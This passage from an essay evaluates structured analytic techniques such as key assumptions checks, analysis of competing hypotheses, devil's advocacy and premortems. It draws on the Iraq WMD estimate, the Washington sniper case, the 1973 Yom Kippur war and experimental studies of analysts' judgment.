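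The panel thought that if the agencies had openly relied on Iraq's past behavior, the estimate "would still have been wrong" but would have been far easier to defend. It called alternative analysis "at best, an incomplete solution". It also doubted that a closer look at Iraqi politics would have helped, because the regional specialists had not imagined that Saddam Hussein would destroy his weapons and still obstruct the inspectors.

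A check would more plausibly have lowered the agencies' confidence. An analyst who went from 95% to 75% that Iraq had biological weapons would still have been wrong, but with a Brier score of 0.56 instead of 0.90. Whether policymakers would have acted differently is unknown, and the panel had no authority to examine how they used the intelligence. One of the main drafters told the panel that the estimate still deserved an "A", presumably because it met the agencies' own standards for analysis.

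### The Washington sniper

Police hunting the Washington sniper in October 2002 found out within weeks that they had the wrong picture. The killers were John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo, who fired from a hole cut in the trunk of their car. The worked example of a key assumptions check on IrregularChat Wiki rates each part of the original picture:

| Assumption | Rating in the example | What police found |
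|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely | Both were male |
| Acts alone | Highly likely | There were two of them |
| Is white | Likely, but risky to rule out others | Both were Black |
| Has military training | Possible | Muhammad was an Army veteran |
| Drives a white van | Credible witness, but over 70,000 such vans | A blue Chevrolet Caprice |

The people who devised this example knew the answer, yet they gave one of the highest ratings to a false assumption and one of the lowest to a true one, so the ratings would not have led police to the killers. The check could have helped by separating the claims, so that a detective could doubt the van without doubting everything else, and a tip about another car would not seem irrelevant.

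Police had such tips. WTOP's *The futile search for a white van in shootings* (2012) reports that a witness saw a dark Caprice at a killing on the second day, and that police received up to a dozen reports about the car over the three weeks. On October 12, the day investigators released a poster of a white truck, Washington's police chief said publicly they were also looking for a Caprice. According to Fox News' *So what about the white van*, the chief leading the investigation seemed to dismiss the question, saying the car was more a matter for law enforcement than for public appeals.

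The search for a van also generated its own evidence. White vans were so common in the suburbs that a witness who had heard the description could spot one near almost any shooting. Such a sighting was about equally likely whether or not the killer drove a van, so it should hardly have changed the odds. Crime Library's *Criminal Profiling* attributes the belief that the sniper was white to a profile offered on television and to the fact that most earlier lone snipers had been white. That base rate was a legitimate way to rank suspects, but it applied to lone snipers, so using it here depended on another false assumption in the table, that the sniper acted alone.

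It is unclear how long the search for a white van delayed the D.C. sniper investigation. A critical article in The Washington Times (2003) alleges that police scorned reports of the snipers' Caprice and recorded its license plate at least ten times during the month of the shootings. The Christian Science Monitor's *The D.C. sniper Call me God* is less harsh, saying that officers checked the plate several times but found nothing wrong with it and were looking for a white van. The checks would have helped only if someone had compared plate records from shootings in different places and asked why one car kept appearing.

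The fullest review, *Managing a Multijurisdictional Case* (Murphy, Wexler and colleagues, 2004), drew on more than 100 interviews about an investigation with over a thousand investigators. It deliberately did not second-guess officials' decisions, so it does not settle the matter. The breakthrough came when police identified the killers. After a radio station broadcast the description of the blue Caprice, listeners found the car within minutes, according to HSToday. A check of assumptions could plausibly have led to an earlier broadcast, but nobody can say how many days earlier.

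### The 1973 war and the devil's advocate office

On October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00. Until that morning, the heads of Israeli military intelligence had rated war as unlikely. Even once the army's command knew that war was coming, it expected the attack at 18:00, according to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry.

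The failed assumption, known as "the conception", was that Egypt would not go to war until it had advanced strike aircraft or missiles to counter the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Intelligence chiefs could state it readily and had good sources for it, but they had not examined whether it was still true. In 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, to seize a strip of the Sinai and force negotiations.

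The intelligence chiefs of the Israeli navy and the Northern Command correctly concluded that the enemy deployments were preparations for war, as did some officers in the south. The head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, also disagreed with the official assessment. But the Agranat Commission found that military intelligence was the only body in the country doing intelligence research, so the government had no other research staff's assessment to compare with the official one.

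The naval and northern officers had not seen all the secret reports on which headquarters relied. This may have helped them avoid headquarters' mistake, because they had to judge the deployments on their own evidence. With full access to the same sources, they would have been more likely to make the same errors as everyone else.

The chiefs also had a way to test the assumption. Israel had placed listening devices in Egypt, and Eli Ze'ira, the director of military intelligence, later testified that he had regarded them as his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. In the week before the war, Colonel Menachem Digli asked Ze'ira several times a day to switch them on, and Ze'ira repeatedly refused, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Ze'ira did not want to risk exposing the devices for a war he considered unlikely, so the assumption went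 untested. Meanwhile, Israeli leaders were reassured by the lack of alarming intercepts.

Of the three cases, this one offers the best argument for a key assumptions check. The check includes asking whether something that was once true is less so now, evidence of a change was already available, and there was a test that would have taken hours. But Ze'ira, who had the authority to act on the result, had already explained away the evidence that a check would have put in front of him.

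After the 1973 war, Shlomo Gazit, the new director of Israeli military intelligence, created a department commonly known as the Devil's Advocate to argue against the prevailing assessment. Since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to the director, bypassing the analysts whose work the department criticizes. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin the peace process, military intelligence still thought the visit might be a deception. In October 2023, Hamas's attack again surprised military intelligence. These failures show that the department can't always prevent mistaken assessments, but any surprises it did prevent would have left little evidence, and Israeli practitioners still dispute how much it contributes.

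The inquiry also recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry do more research of their own, to end the army's monopoly. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* traces this idea to Yigael Yadin, a member of the inquiry, who had proposed it about a decade earlier in a report that nobody acted on. Yadin therefore did not learn the idea from the war, though it may still be a good one.

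### Why failures are weak evidence

All three cases are famous because the judgment failed, so they cannot show how often unexamined assumptions do harm. Suppose 900 of 1,000 intelligence judgments depend on an unchecked assumption, and one in ten judgments fails whether or not its assumptions were checked. Investigators who study the 100 failures will find an unchecked assumption in 90 of them and may well blame it, although checking makes no difference in this example. To see that, they would also need to study the 900 successes, where unchecked assumptions are just as common.

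Inquiries rarely examine successes, but the WMD Commission examined one. Intelligence agencies correctly assessed the state of Libya's nuclear and chemical programs, and the commission credited this largely to new ways of collecting information. This suggests that the agencies may have misjudged Iraq because they had collected very little information there, rather than because of hidden assumptions. If better sources make the difference, checking assumptions is most useful for revealing how poor the existing sources are.

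In a large organization, somebody doubts nearly every judgment, so the presence of doubters proves less than it seems to. Judging whether managers should have listened to the officer who distrusted Curveball would require knowing how often similar warnings about other sources turned out to be unfounded, and no inquiry has counted them. Witnesses also testify after they know the outcome, which gives people who doubted a reason to remember it and people who ignored them a reason to forget.

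Hindsight also removes the hardest part of the audit, which is finding the false assumption. Anyone who knows that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction can easily pick out the assumption that it did. An analyst in 2002 would have had a list more like the 30 assumptions of varying quality that GPT-4 found in the North Korea report, without knowing which one was false. Testing a language model on these cases has the same problem, because its training data almost certainly includes their outcomes.

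### RAND's review of 63 intelligence products

Researchers can avoid selecting for failures by sampling ordinary reports before anyone knows which will prove wrong. Artner and colleagues did this in a 2016 RAND study. They read 29 CIA assessments from July 2014, 14 products from the same month by the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013.

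Structured techniques appeared in 18 of the 63 documents (six CIA assessments, four Council products and eight from the mixed group). In three of the 18, they appeared only in a box or an appendix. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, though the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers. In interviews, many analysts complained that the techniques took too long, a problem that a language model could largely solve.

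Most of the 18 reports laid out alternative scenarios, and only one was built around a key assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if that assumption were wrong. In an appendix they gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and said how critical it was to the conclusion. This is close to what an audit should produce. The reviewers thought it would be most useful to specialists, since a senior official might only want the most likely outcome.

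Papers that used the techniques were clearly better at considering alternatives, and generally better at separating assumptions from judgments and setting out their logic. Many of the others were well informed, but they tended to predict a single outcome by assuming that current trends would continue. One Council memorandum depended on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought could be challenged.

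The structured papers also had gaps. Most of the scenario papers in the mixed group did not explain how the analysts arrived at their scenarios, and one CIA paper named two decisive factors without explaining the choice. Few listed concrete signs that would show which scenario was coming true. Another CIA paper set out rival forecasts from a "Team A" and a "Team B" without making clear whether the analysts disagreed or were doing an exercise. Readers need to know this because only real disagreement is evidence about the state of expert opinion. In these papers, the technique had moved the hidden assumptions into the choice of scenarios.

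Artner and colleagues present the review as a pilot whose results do not generalize to other intelligence products. The analysts chose when to use a technique, so the 18 papers may differ from the rest in topic, time or analyst skill. Part of the advantage also comes from the scoring criteria, since a paper that uses a scenario technique will naturally score well on whether it considers alternatives.

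The reviewers also did not examine accuracy, and covering more possibilities does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate. A paper that describes three ways a government could fall, and gives them a combined chance of 15%, makes the same forecast as one that only gives the government an 85% chance of surviving. The first paper will still look wiser if the government falls.

Extra scenarios may even make forecasts less accurate. The reviewers cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios had this effect, as one might expect if describing an outcome makes it seem more likely. They also cite Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, who reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen. On that view, scenarios can be useful without improving forecasts, so their usefulness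 is not evidence of accuracy.

To test accuracy, Artner and colleagues suggest revisiting factual questions that the agencies could not answer at the time but can answer now, such as the performance of a secret foreign weapon that has since been used in battle. Researchers could then see whether the techniques had helped analysts reach the right answer when it contradicted conventional wisdom. Artner and colleagues also call for controlled experiments comparing groups of analysts who use a technique with groups who do not, since most earlier experiments had tested people working alone.

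## Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses

ACH suits the controlled experiments that RAND's reviewers wanted because it produces a ranking of hypotheses that researchers can check against a correct answer. A few tests had already been run by the time of the RAND review, with small samples and mixed results.

In January 2000, Robert Folker, an Air Force master sergeant, published an experiment on structured methods in the military's regional intelligence centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, he found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. Later experiments have not repeated that result. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments, not including Folker's, and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. David Mandel, a Canadian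 defense psychologist, co-wrote the review and helped run three of the six experiments.

In 2008, Paul Lehner and three colleagues tested the claim that ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes. They gave 24 people evidence in stages, with the later evidence pointing a different way from the earlier evidence, and measured how much people's confidence in their first hypothesis affected their ratings of the later evidence. ACH reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. As Dhami and colleagues point out, some people in the comparison group knew ACH and may have used it. The experiment also had only about six people in each of its four conditions, so it can't support a firm conclusion either way.

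### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The largest test of ACH on working analysts took place at a British intelligence organization. Two papers report on it and should count as one experiment. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyzed the analysts' final probabilities, and a 2019 paper by Dhami and colleagues analyzed the same analysts' written working.

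The 50 analysts were taking a training course. On average, they were 28 years old and had 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day class on ACH and then told them to use its eight steps on the task. The other half worked however they liked and took the class afterwards.

The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. Their government had captured a man at random, and they had to estimate the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The briefing gave each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members with each of 12 features. For example, 90% of the Conda but 10% of the Acanda are under 40. The man was under 40, did not practice a religion, spoke both local languages and so on. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could trust his answers.

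With these numbers, Bayes' rule gives a correct answer, as long as the features are independent within each tribe:

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population (base rate) | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability from the 12 features alone | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Correct probability, using both | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Features inconsistent with the tribe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

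The second and fourth rows follow from the percentages in the briefing but do not appear in the papers. The second row shows that an analyst who ignored the base rates would pick the Acanda, in fact the least likely tribe. The fourth row applies Heuer's rule, counting a feature as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half of the tribe's members match the man on it. Three tribes tie for first place, and the Dengo, the second most likely tribe, come last. Giving double weight to the features on which only 10% of a tribe match him doesn't break the tie. On this task, even an analyst who used ACH carefully could easily have gone wrong.

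Probabilities are coherent if they obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100% when exactly one hypothesis must be true. The untrained analysts' four probabilities added up to 154% on average, and the ACH users' to 177%. When the researchers asked only whether the man was friendly or hostile, the totals were 98% and 95%. Support theory predicts this unpacking effect, and ACH did not reduce it.

The untrained analysts' probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average and the ACH users' by 26. Random numbers would have been off by 33. With only 25 people in each group, the five-point gap could be due to chance. The results are compatible with ACH making analysts from about 2 points more accurate to 11 points less accurate. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't prove that ACH does harm.

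ACH users ranked the tribes about as badly as the untrained analysts, though supporters of ACH might say that Heuer meant it only for ranking hypotheses. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 for ACH users and 0.24 for untrained analysts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the Conda as most likely, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion, compared with the one in four expected from guessing.

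### What the matrix changed

ACH did help analysts with one task, judging how useful each piece of evidence was. Mandel and colleagues asked the analysts how useful each feature was for identifying the tribe, and compared their answers with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The correlation was 0.68 for ACH users and 0.17 for the others. Going through the evidence row by row apparently taught ACH users which features were most useful.

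The ACH users did not turn their knowledge of the features into better probabilities. Untrained analysts who rated the features well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship among the ACH users. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH makes people compare hypotheses one piece of evidence at a time and then combine the evidence with a crude count.

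The written working supports part of this explanation. Three of the 25 ACH users took the base rates into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. ACH has no step for base rates, and the half-day class may have led people to think that the matrix contained everything they needed. Twenty of the ACH users had ties between tribes, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four.

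Dhami and colleagues also found that most of the 25 ACH users didn't follow the technique. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as Heuer's rule requires. Nineteen added up the evidence for and against each tribe, which is arguably more sensible because it discards less information. Only one ACH user applied the same scoring standard to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Four of the five consistent scorers picked the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 inconsistent ones. All but one of the five were untrained, so this result supports consistent scoring rather than ACH.

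A language model could remove the inconsistency by filling in the whole matrix to one standard, but the three-way tie would remain because it comes from Heuer's rule.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues found two ways for someone else to reduce the errors after the analysts have finished. The first is to correct incoherent probabilities. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100% is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Correcting all 50 analysts' answers this way cut their average error from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH users about twice as much as the others, since more of their error came from inflated totals. After the correction, the two groups were about equally accurate. Dividing each number by the total instead worked slightly better, with an average error of 13 points.

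The second is to average several people's answers. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Averaging only three analysts' answers achieved most of this gain. Giving the more coherent analysts extra weight did not help.

The analysts' poor initial accuracy accounts for much of these gains. Correcting random numbers also reduces their error, from 33 points to 21, and averaging many random answers reduces it further by pulling the estimate for every tribe toward 25%. Answering 25% for each tribe would have given an error of only about 13 points, less than that of the average analyst after correction. Copying the four base rates from the briefing would have given an error of about 10 points, nearly matching the 50 analysts combined. However, the ranking of the tribes improved as the researchers averaged more analysts, a benefit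 that cannot come from noise, since averaging random answers had no such effect.

Even so, the two methods require almost no extra work, while ACH took a half-day class and a morning or afternoon of work without improving accuracy. But the two methods are limited substitutes for an audit. Correction works only if the analyst has given probabilities for a full set of outcomes, so it cannot be applied to a single estimate, such as an 80% chance that the ceasefire will hold. Averaging also does not remove an assumption that all the analysts share.

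Mandel and colleagues mention two more statistical methods that agencies could use, which are adjusting analysts' forecasts and running prediction markets. Canadian analysts' strategic forecasts have tended to be underconfident, and making them more extreme removed much of that bias. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that a classified prediction market in which American analysts bet on events was substantially more accurate than ordinary analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019) favors testing such methods, but thinks readers should be somewhat skeptical of that result and of the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explains it.

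### Are the tasks too artificial?

Unlike real analysts, participants in the tribes experiment got a complete list of hypotheses, exact percentages and a truthful captive. Mandel and colleagues admit this, but reply that real problems are harder in all these respects, and that they see no reason for ACH to help there if it fails on an easy problem.

The reply is convincing about the scoring rule, since vaguer evidence won't make a count of minuses more accurate. It is less convincing about the first steps of ACH, in which analysts think of hypotheses and ask what evidence is missing. The briefing had already done this for them, and the truth serum ruled out deception, which analysts often worry about. The task contained no hidden assumption to find. The early steps may help, since 23 of the 25 ACH users listed all 12 features, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts.

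Other researchers have used tasks closer to real intelligence work. Martha Whitesmith (2019) had people reason about an intelligence scenario and found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which they read the evidence. Her sample had seven intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students, according to a reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a web annotation service. Seven people are too few to show whether ACH works differently for intelligence staff.

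*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Neither method improved accuracy among the 147 Canadian participants. Participants using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A group's average judgment was better before its members used ACH than after, and the gap grew with group size, as one would expect if ACH pushed everyone's errors in the same direction.

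In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried to answer the objection about artificial tasks. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was vague in the way intelligence reports are. For example, one answer might be "likely" according to a background check, and each informant had a standard rating for reliability and credibility.

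Such cases have no correct answer, so the researchers first asked participants what probability they would attach to each phrase and rating. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and trusts a top-rated informant 95% and an informant of unknown reliability 55%. If the background check says the suspect is likely a street artist, the informant of unknown reliability agrees, and the top-rated informant says gang member, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that the suspect is a gang member. The researchers could then compare each person's answers with what that person's own numbers implied.

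ACH users came no closer to those implied answers than people who used no technique. Both groups were far too cautious, giving answers that averaged 13 points from 50% when their own numbers implied 33. Both also gave the two possibilities a combined probability well over 100%. When the same case came up again with the street artist and the gang member swapped, ACH users' answers differed by 22 points on average and the others' by 18, a gap on the borderline of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim as likely to be false as true should have had no effect, but it had about 30% of the effect of one that was certainly true. The researchers did not ask people who didn't use ACH to rate the evidence, so they may have the same fault.

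These participants weren't analysts, and they learned ACH from one slide and some on-screen instructions. The study also measured whether their judgments were self-consistent, which is a weaker test than whether they were right. But replacing the earlier task's exact percentages with realistically vague information did not reveal a benefit from ACH.

### Does the layout of the matrix help?

Dhami, Belton, De Werd, Hadzhieva and Wicke (2024) tested the matrix separately from the rest of the technique. They gave 161 people at a British university 12 pieces of evidence, already rated for consistency with two hypotheses. Some people saw the ratings in Heuer's layout, with a column for each hypothesis. Others saw a table with a row for each hypothesis or read the ratings in paragraphs. The researchers designed one task so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis,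 and people who considered the evidence against would choose the other.

Most people with a row for each hypothesis avoided the trap, while most of those with Heuer's layout or the text fell into it. The layout didn't affect whether people took the credibility of the evidence into account; about three-quarters did in every group. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a web guide to the technique, concludes that the most distinctive part of ACH failed when tested. One task with two hypotheses is weak support for that conclusion, and a study of the layout alone can't show what happens when analysts fill in the matrix themselves. Still, swapping a table's rows and columns is easy, and software could do it.

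The same researchers then gave four tasks in Heuer's layout to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% (nine people) relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with a third of those who relied only on contrary evidence.

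If most analysts already weigh both sides, ACH has little confirmation bias to correct, and telling them to ignore supporting evidence may make their judgments worse. In Heuer's defense, the reader on Hypothesis suggests that analysts may show less of the bias today because his work has been common knowledge in the profession for decades.

### Brief training and solitary analysts

The British analysts had only half a day to learn ACH's eight steps, and more practice might have made them use it properly. But Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that a British defense manual departs from Heuer's version by having analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Researchers have therefore tested ACH as people use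 it, which is what matters most to an agency deciding whether to require it. Longer training could make analysts follow Heuer's rule more closely, but the rule itself produces the wrong ranking on the tribes task.

The defense that ACH works best in teams is harder to dismiss, because the experiments described so far tested people working alone. Heuer thought that the matrix could show colleagues exactly where they disagree and make the argument less personal. In a 2008 study, Convertino and colleagues had nine three-person groups of students work with a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. But every group used ACH, so the study cannot show whether groups without it would have done better or worse.

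### The matrix as a record

Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the technique for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. The audit trail is useful even if the technique doesn't make judgments more accurate. A manager who reads a matrix can see that the analyst considered a rival explanation and can question a particular cell, so few people would want to go back to an unexplained estimate of 80%.

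An audit trail is useful only if the conclusion follows from it, though. Dhami and colleagues compared each ACH user's final conclusion with that user's revised matrix and found a mismatch for nine of the 25. Among the 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could check in this way, every conclusion matched. A reviewer who relied on the matrices would have been misled about how those nine ACH users reached their conclusions.

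The scores are also hard to interpret. Mandel and colleagues give an example that can be applied to the ceasefire. Suppose three analysts agree that five reports count mildly against the truce holding and three count somewhat more strongly against an attack. ACH lets them score a report −1 for "inconsistent" or −2 for "highly inconsistent", but has no rule for when to use which. All three analysts give the truce −5. The first uses −2 readily and gives the attack −6, so the truce comes out as more likely. The second uses −2 twice and gets a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases and gives the attack −3, so the attack comes out as more likely. A reviewer would see a serious disagreement, even though the analysts agree about all the evidence.

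This weakens the case for ACH as a record but does not eliminate it, because a reviewer needs the matrix to see that the conclusion doesn't match it. ACH users were also much more likely to check how much their conclusion depended on a few items (15 did, compared with one untrained analyst). An experiment could settle whether matrices help reviewers by giving them reports with and without matrices and counting the errors they catch, but none of these studies did this.

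The experiment on the tribes is the clearest example so far of how false rigor can arise. The ACH users did better work than colleagues who used no method, by the standards that reviewers apply to intelligence reports. They all drew a matrix, most of them tested their conclusions, and more of them listed all the evidence. But their probabilities were no more accurate than their colleagues', and may have been less accurate. ACH users may not notice this. According to Product on Purpose, Otzipka (2025) found that people who used ACH to judge a suspect's guilt became significantly more confident, with no gain in accuracy and no reduction in bias.

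## Experiments on devil's advocacy and premortems

The ACH experiments mostly tested people working alone, but devil's advocacy and the premortem are techniques for groups. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons why. Both techniques depend on someone in the group being able to name the weak point, and on the group then acting on it. The CIA did not act when an operations officer objected to relying on Curveball. Ideally, an experiment would measure both the objections and what the group did about them, but few have.

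### Assigned critics and real dissenters

By 1980, management researchers were comparing ways of building disagreement into decisions. Some people received only an expert's recommendation, while others also heard from a devil's advocate, who attacked the recommendation without proposing another. A third method, dialectical inquiry, is closer to an assumption audit. The critic identifies the assumptions behind the recommendation, reverses them, and builds a rival plan from the result for the group to debate. In the ceasefire example, a devil's advocate would give reasons to doubt the 80% forecast, while a critic using dialectical inquiry would assume that the wages stop and write a new forecast on that basis.

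*A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) statistically pooled the results of experiments on the two methods and reached different conclusions from an earlier review. If the conclusions depend on how a reviewer combines the studies, neither review's conclusions deserve much trust.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, affects people's thinking the same way as authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. In a first experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more arguments for the view they already held, whereas authentic dissent had led people to reconsider. But the participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have made the objections easier to dismiss.

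Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the second privately disagreed with it, and did not know the third's private view. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

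The most telling case is the advocate who believed the assigned position. This advocate differed from an authentic dissenter mainly in having been told to object, and that was enough to weaken the effect of the dissent. This may be because people treat an assigned objection as a step in the procedure. They complete the step by answering the objection, and in doing so they rehearse the case for their original view. If so, an AI model that a group tells to object would have the same problem.

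Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied how groups look for information in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations and asked each privately which option they preferred. They then formed groups of three in which either all members preferred the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

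Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent confirmation bias in the groups' search for information. The researchers found that confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because groups whose members agree feel confident and see little need to look for contrary information. A devil's advocate does little to reduce that agreement if everyone knows the advocate is playing a role.

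Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a losing option. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Only the groups that disagreed from the start and also had a devil's advocate became less inclined to stay with a losing option.

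An advocate may be better at getting existing doubts heard than at creating new ones, which would explain why the advocate did less than real disagreement in one study and helped in the other. The procedure makes it harder for the majority in a divided group to ignore the person who disagrees, but in a group that agrees, it produces a speech that nobody believes. Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009), in *Dissent as a facilitator*, argue that dissent stimulates people to process and exchange information in general, which would explain why an advocate needs some real dissent in the group to work with.

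This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the studies measured different things (ideas, information searches and spending) and none of them scored probability forecasts. But it suggests that a manager could easily start by asking each member for a private forecast, as both experiments on groups of three did. Suppose five analysts privately give the ceasefire 82%, 80%, 80%, 78% and 45%. The manager should ask the fifth analyst to explain, and might use a devil's advocate to make sure the others engage with the answer. If all five say about 80%, an advocate may make them more confident. Artner and colleagues also cite studies in which devil's advocacy increased people's confidence in the hypothesis they preferred.

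Authentic dissent has drawbacks that a short experiment among strangers may not reveal. Rice University's business school describes research that linked disagreement about strategy among senior managers to worse decisions and worse company performance. Managers who feel they have been in a fight retreat to their own side and stop listening. Failing companies may also give their managers more to disagree about, so poor performance could explain part of the link. Still, colleagues who have to keep working together have reasons to avoid conflict that experimental participants lack.

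Nemeth describes a form of assigned dissent that might work nearly as well as authentic dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she tells of investors who, after choosing a stock, require someone to spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent", unlike a ten-minute chat with a devil's advocate. This is an observation about one group of investors, not a controlled test. If she is right, effort can partly make up for a lack of conviction. A language model could write such a memo in a minute, but then nobody in the group would have spent several days thinking about why they might be wrong.

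### What a premortem does to confidence

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for people who have doubts about a plan but are reluctant to voice them. As *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes it, the team hears the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down possible reasons for the failure on their own, especially reasons that would normally seem impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all are recorded. Afterwards, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

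In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The plan had depended on the hidden assumption that the laptops were fast enough.

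Klein supports the technique with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that Klein misstates the finding. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen, and the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. An analyst who lists 13 ways the truce could collapse instead of 10 may have added only far-fetched ones.

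Later experiments tested whether a premortem makes people less confident in a plan. Collins reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. The students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. That increase was justified only if their solutions improved the plan.

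Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students assess a university's plan to respond to a security breach by telling everyone to change their password within five days or lose network access. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence in the plan fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who did the unrelated task, while students who imagined success did not differ from the unrelated-task group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group, but an experiment this small could easily miss a difference.

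Lowering confidence improves forecasts only when people are overconfident. Suppose that premortems lower all of an office's 80% forecasts to 70%. If the forecast events happen 60% of the time, the office's expected Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.25. If they happen 90% of the time, it worsens from 0.10 to 0.13. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose strategic forecasts were underconfident would probably have done worse after a premortem that made them less confident in every forecast.

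A useful premortem should lower confidence in weak plans more than in strong ones. The experiments with the flu lockdown and the password change each used a single plan, so they could not test this. Researchers could test it by giving people several plans whose outcomes the researchers already know, and checking whether a premortem makes people better at distinguishing the plans that succeeded from those that failed.

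### What a premortem does to plans

Some researchers have measured results instead of feelings. Collins, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real project that had run into a serious problem nobody had foreseen.

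A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested more effective changes to the plan, and were better at finding risks that the real project had missed.

This is the best evidence that a premortem can uncover hidden assumptions, because the teams' answers could be checked against what happened in the project. However, the sample was only about 20 teams working on one problem. A team that lists more risks is also more likely to include the one that happened, so a fuller test would count false alarms too.

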